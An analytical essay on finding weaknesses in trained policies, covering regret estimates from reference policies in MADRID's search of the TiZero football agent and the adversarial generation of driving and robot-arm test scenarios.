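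Because the 10,000 scenarios are a random sample, "the worst 1%" has a definite meaning, whereas a MADRID archive doesn't show how common its scenarios are. But random sampling is a poor way to find rare weaknesses. A mistake that occurs in one scenario in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000. A directed search such as MADRID is better suited to finding it, and fresh plays can then measure how serious it is.

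## Which weaknesses does a diversity search reward, and which does it miss?

Fresh plays remove the inflation caused by luck, but even an exact score can rank weaknesses in the wrong order. MADRID favours mistakes that at least one of its reference policies avoids and that affect the score within 13 seconds. If every reference makes the same mistake as the target, it scores zero, however serious it is. From here on, we assume every score is exact to keep these biases separate from luck.

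### A fault that every reference shares

If a reference policy plays a scenario exactly as the target does, its cross-play result equals the target's self-play result. The estimated regret is then zero, even if both play terribly.

In the invented example below, the target is a football policy, and the two references are an older checkpoint (a version of the target saved during training) and a scripted bot.

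| Scenario | True regret | Estimate from older checkpoint | Estimate from bot | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault that all checkpoints share | 1.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A skill the target has forgotten | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A poor passing choice | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Comparing the target with the checkpoint ranks the most serious fault last. The checkpoint still has the forgotten skill, so the comparison measures that loss exactly, but the checkpoint passes almost as badly as the target. Comparing the target with the bot completely reverses the true order of the faults, because the bot passes well but does little else well.

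Taking the higher estimate gives the right values for the forgotten skill and the poor pass, and puts them in the right order. It can't give the right value for the shared fault, because neither reference plays that scenario well. Averaging the two estimates would be worse, because every useless reference would lower the average, while adding a reference can never lower an exact maximum.

The maximum is less useful for deciding which scenarios to store. If all three scenarios fell in the same cell, MADRID's separate grids would keep the forgotten skill in the checkpoint's grid and the poor pass in the bot's. A single grid scored by the maximum would keep only the forgotten skill, and neither method would keep the shared fault. It therefore makes sense to collect scenarios in separate grids and rank them by the maximum afterwards.

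Most of MADRID's references are checkpoints of the target, so the search is close to differential testing in software engineering. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) explains that engineers run the same inputs through several versions of a system and treat any disagreement as a possible bug. Comparing successive versions is a good way to find skills that an update has damaged, but it can't find a mistake that every version makes, because the versions agree.

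Some researchers exclude shared failures on purpose. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) compares a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system with the system it was meant to replace. The search earns a reward when the new system lets two aircraft come too close and loses the same amount when the old one does. This helps an engineer check whether the replacement makes anything worse, but it misses dangers that neither system prevents.

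### What the football references exposed

Samvelyan and colleagues found that MADRID's regret scores rose with later TiZero checkpoints, and that the scripted bots gave about as much regret as checkpoints from the middle of training. If shared faults were the main influence on the scores, the latest checkpoints should have given the lowest regret, because they presumably play most like the finished TiZero.

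Late checkpoints probably average higher because a more skilled reference converts more of its chances. A reference also needs to do better than TiZero in only one scenario per cell, so it could share most of TiZero's faults and still fill its grid with high scores. The higher average therefore doesn't mean that late checkpoints expose more of TiZero's weaknesses.

The bots did expose particular mistakes. In their most common type of scenario, TiZero hesitates in front of goal and loses the ball, while the bot shoots immediately. All three bots also consistently passed to better-placed teammates in situations where TiZero kept the ball. Samvelyan and colleagues credit only "the reference policies" with exposing the other nine kinds of mistake, so it is unclear whether each came from checkpoints, bots or both.

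Removing the bots and checking which kinds of mistake disappear would show how much they add. Even the hard bot has a much lower match rating than TiZero, and the three bots account for only 6% of the archive, so anyone choosing references by match strength or average regret might leave them out and lose much of the evidence about passing and hesitation.

### How much the reference matters in driving tests

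Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect more directly in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. They generated crashes, then reran them with a model of a careful driver in place of the driving program. They counted a crash against the program only if the careful driver avoided it. The other vehicle follows the same path both times, so the test ignores how it might have reacted to a different driver.

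The main reference model, which follows a UN regulation, avoided 88.7% of the crashes, and the other two avoided 79.7% and 97.1%. All three avoided the same 73.8% of crashes, and none of them avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether the crash counts as the program's fault depends on which model is used as the reference.

The models also can only brake, not steer around an obstacle. At German roundabouts, where vehicles often approach from the side, the main model avoided only 57.5% of the crashes. Xiao and colleagues point out that braking alone resolves fewer of these conflicts. Some of the other 42.5% may well be steering mistakes by the program, but comparing it with a model that never steers cannot show which ones.

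Even a reference that rarely crashes can miss an easy solution. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a simple reactive planner failed in 8% of the generated scenarios. In seven of its eight failures, it caused a collision that the braking response used to check the scenarios would have avoided. A researcher who used the reactive planner as the only reference would wrongly conclude that those collisions were unavoidable.

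### Slow mistakes and mistakes that cost no goal

Because MADRID counts only goals in the first 13 seconds, it favours mistakes with immediate consequences. A bad shot from close range can immediately waste a likely goal. A careless midfield pass might raise the chance of conceding in the next 13 seconds by only five percentage points, which gives a regret of 0.05, although it could do more damage over the next minute. This may be another reason why regret tended to be higher near the goal the reference was attacking, but that is an inference, because Samvelyan and colleagues did not vary the reward or the length of play.

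Every scenario also takes place at the beginning of a match, so the search can't find mistakes that TiZero makes only when protecting a lead or when it needs a late goal.

One remedy would be to score an unfinished play by each team's chance of scoring next. That needs a value network, which would bring back the prediction errors that affect estimates without a reference. Playing a sample of the scenarios to the end of the match would be slower but would avoid those errors.

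Driving tests can miss faults in a similar way. To judge whether a collision was avoidable, *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) checks whether a generic controller had enough room or time in the last two seconds before impact. A driver who takes a blind corner too fast may have neither by then. The check would classify that crash as unavoidable, although the driver could have prevented it by slowing down earlier. The paper describes its measure as weak evidence of a correctable fault and says it doesn't replace a fuller analysis.

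### What a cell can hide

MADRID keeps one scenario for each ball position in each reference's grid, so an own goal can replace a poor pass that starts from the same part of the pitch. Under the same rule, a single habit such as constant sprinting could fill dozens of cells, so the number of high-scoring cells is not a count of separate weaknesses. Nobody has measured how common either problem is in the football archive.

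In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead sort scenarios by the internal activity of their targets, which are neural networks that control a robot arm. At the start of each trial, they record the activity of the last layer before the network outputs an action, compress it to two numbers, and use those to place the scenario in a 100 × 100 grid. This separates scenes that affect the network differently, even if the objects are in similar places. It may still put two different failures in one cell if they begin alike, and a change of lighting could move a scenario to a new cell without producing a new kind of failure.

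A more direct approach is to group failures by what happened. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) clusters recordings of how each test unfolded and treats each cluster as a distinct type of failure. It measures the variety of starting conditions separately. For football, the recordings would show where players moved and what they did with the ball, so a hundred shots taken at a sprint might count as one weakness.

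The features that define the cells also determine which patterns a researcher can see. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) generated encounters with road users who emerge from behind an obstacle, and varied how long the hazard was visible before the expected collision. In matched encounters with cyclists, the planner PDM-Closed crashed 59.1% of the time with the shortest warning and 5.5% with the longest, while the learned planner LatentDriver crashed more often when it had more warning. A grid sorted by the cyclist's position would put short and long warnings in the same cell and keep only the worst case, which would hide these opposite trends.

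### Positions that a match may never reach

MADRID's initial scenarios place the twenty outfield players and the ball at random. All 21 lengthwise positions are drawn from the same range, so each player and the ball are equally likely to be furthest forward. The chance that one of TiZero's ten outfield players is furthest forward is 10/21, or about 48%. That player is in an offside position, ahead of the ball and every defender except the goalkeeper. Nearly half of the random starts therefore give TiZero a teammate it must not pass to.

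This calculation shows that the search starts with unusually many opportunities for offside passes, though it doesn't show that such passes are rare in real matches. Counting how often TiZero makes the same mistake in full matches would show how much the mistake matters. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a similar tension as the central challenge in searching for dangerous traffic scenarios, which should expose failures but also be possible.

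Even for positions that play can reach, regret measures how large a loss is, not how often it happens. A mistake that loses one goal once in 10,000 matches has higher regret than one that loses a third of a goal in every match.

Lee and colleagues dealt with both problems by searching for the most probable failures. They took starting positions for two aircraft from a statistical model based on radar records, then rewarded the search when it reached a near-collision through likely events. The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 starting situations.

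Some of these near-collisions were still implausible. In one, an aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended unusually fast, a combination the researchers call operationally very rare. In others, a pilot first steered in the opposite direction to the system's instruction. Real pilots don't normally do this, but the simulated ones continue their own random manoeuvres for five seconds before responding. A search that uses a probability model will tend to find events to which the model assigns too much probability.

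### Teams made of identical copies

All ten of TiZero's outfield players use the same network, and each reference also controls a whole team, so MADRID never tests a TiZero player alongside unfamiliar teammates. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that teammates who share a network can learn to coordinate in ways that work only in the conditions they trained in. MADRID's unusual starting positions can expose that problem, but not weaknesses that appear only with different teammates. Replacing ten players at once also makes it hard to tell whether the whole team played badly or one player made a mistake.

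Mixed teams would fill this gap, but their results would need careful interpretation. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studied partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Partners that were rewarded for doing badly with anyone but their own teammates learned to sabotage the shared task. This made their cross-play scores deceptively low, because the partner was causing the failure. Old checkpoints of TiZero have no such incentive, so they would be safer teammates for a test. But they are also weaker players, so a poor result would not necessarily show a weakness in TiZero.

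### Other ways to score a scenario

The next table adds invented returns and frequencies to the three earlier scenarios, along with a position that no policy could save.

| Scenario | Target's return | Best possible return | True regret | Times per 1,000 matches | Regret × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless position | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Fault that all checkpoints share | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
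| Forgotten skill | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Poor passing choice | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |

A search for the lowest return would choose the hopeless position. Ranking by true regret would put the shared fault first, and ranking by regret weighted by frequency would put the poor pass first.

Scoring by lowest return needs no reference, but the driving results suggest that it finds many unavoidable failures. Xiao and colleagues tested three existing methods that search for collisions, and their main careful-driver model could avoid only 7%, 21% and 45% of the crashes, compared with 88.7% for their own method. The difference can't be credited to the score alone, because their reward formula also rewards collisions and has no term for whether the careful driver avoids them. When they simplified the part that generates the other vehicle's movements, the figure for their method fell to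 45.2%, so more realistic movements may explain much of the improvement.

Zhao and colleagues score each scenario by the target's failure rate, but set the score to zero if the target fails all four trials. A single success proves that the task is possible. But a scenario that the target fails 90% of the time has a 66% chance of scoring zero. On average, the score is highest for a scenario with a failure rate of 63%. This suits their purpose of collecting successful examples for further training, but it would hide many of the target's worst weaknesses.

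**Regret weighted by likelihood** is the best guide to losses in ordinary play, provided the frequencies are right. It is less suitable for measuring exploitability, because an opponent who knows about a rare fault can try to steer the game towards it. The shared fault occurs once in 1,000 matches against ordinary opponents but might occur in every match against a deliberate attacker.

Training a new attacker for each scenario could find a fault that all the references share, but it would take much more compute. Even at one GPU-hour per scenario, 5,000 candidates would need 208 GPU-days, compared with eight and a half for MADRID's search with one reference. Imperfect training would also favour faults that are easy to learn to exploit. Training attackers only on a random sample of the scenarios that every reference scores near zero would take less compute. The share of those scenarios in which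 an attacker finds a large gain would indicate how much the references miss.

A planner searches through possible actions instead of learning a new policy. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* measures how much search improves a policy's results against a fixed opponent. If the target policy were both the opponent and the policy being improved, this gain would estimate regret. The paper divides the gain by the room left for improvement, which makes different games comparable but would distort a ranking of weaknesses, because raising a return from 0.9 to a perfect 1 would get the same score as raising it from 0 to 1. In football, a planner would also struggle with the number of choices, since ten players with 19 actions each have about six trillion combinations at every step.

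Planning is more practical for a single car. Ma and colleagues try up to 1,316 manoeuvres, with different changes of speed and direction, until they find a safe one. Unlike the careful-driver models, their planner can steer, but it is also given the hazard's exact future movement. It may therefore avoid a collision that no real driver could. Its success doesn't give a lower bound on regret, just as a poker attacker's success doesn't if the attacker can see the other player's cards.

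*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) compares several scores on the same 96 simulated drives. The 20 drives ranked highest by regret and the 20 ranked highest by the size of the car's prediction errors overlapped by only 35%, because many wrong predictions, such as one about a distant vehicle, had no effect on the car. Another measure, which flagged a drive if its return was low compared with what the car had predicted, flagged all 96.

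They then retrained the prediction network on 20 drives chosen in different ways. In test scenes with high regret, choosing the drives by regret reduced collision cost by 65%, compared with 33% for a random choice. This is encouraging, but there were only three such scenes.

The regret score from Nakamura and colleagues also can't expose a badly chosen goal, because it uses the car's own reward function to determine the best action in hindsight. If that function gave safety too little weight, the car's action and the reference action would reflect the same mistake. The score can still expose bad predictions, which is what they designed it for.

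### Why cheap references are still useful

With a reference policy, each genuine hit comes with a recording of better play from the same position against the same opponent, which a low return alone doesn't provide. Weak references have another advantage, because if the easy bot does better than TiZero, avoiding the mistake can't require exceptional skill. By contrast, a specially trained attacker might win through a strategy that took millions of games to discover.

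The recording doesn't show which of the reference's actions led to the goal, but a researcher could find out by handing control back to TiZero at different moments. If TiZero still scores after the reference has played only the first second, the important action probably came in that second.

Researchers can also train the target on the better play. Ma and colleagues trained LatentDriver on the safe manoeuvres their planner found. On new encounters where the car could still avoid the hazard after seeing it, LatentDriver's collision rate fell by 54.8 percentage points. But when they removed the hazard, the retrained LatentDriver covered 12.7 metres less in eight seconds. Training on the best action in a stored scenario can therefore teach a habit that worsens performance elsewhere, and a search that scores each scenario separately cannot detect this.
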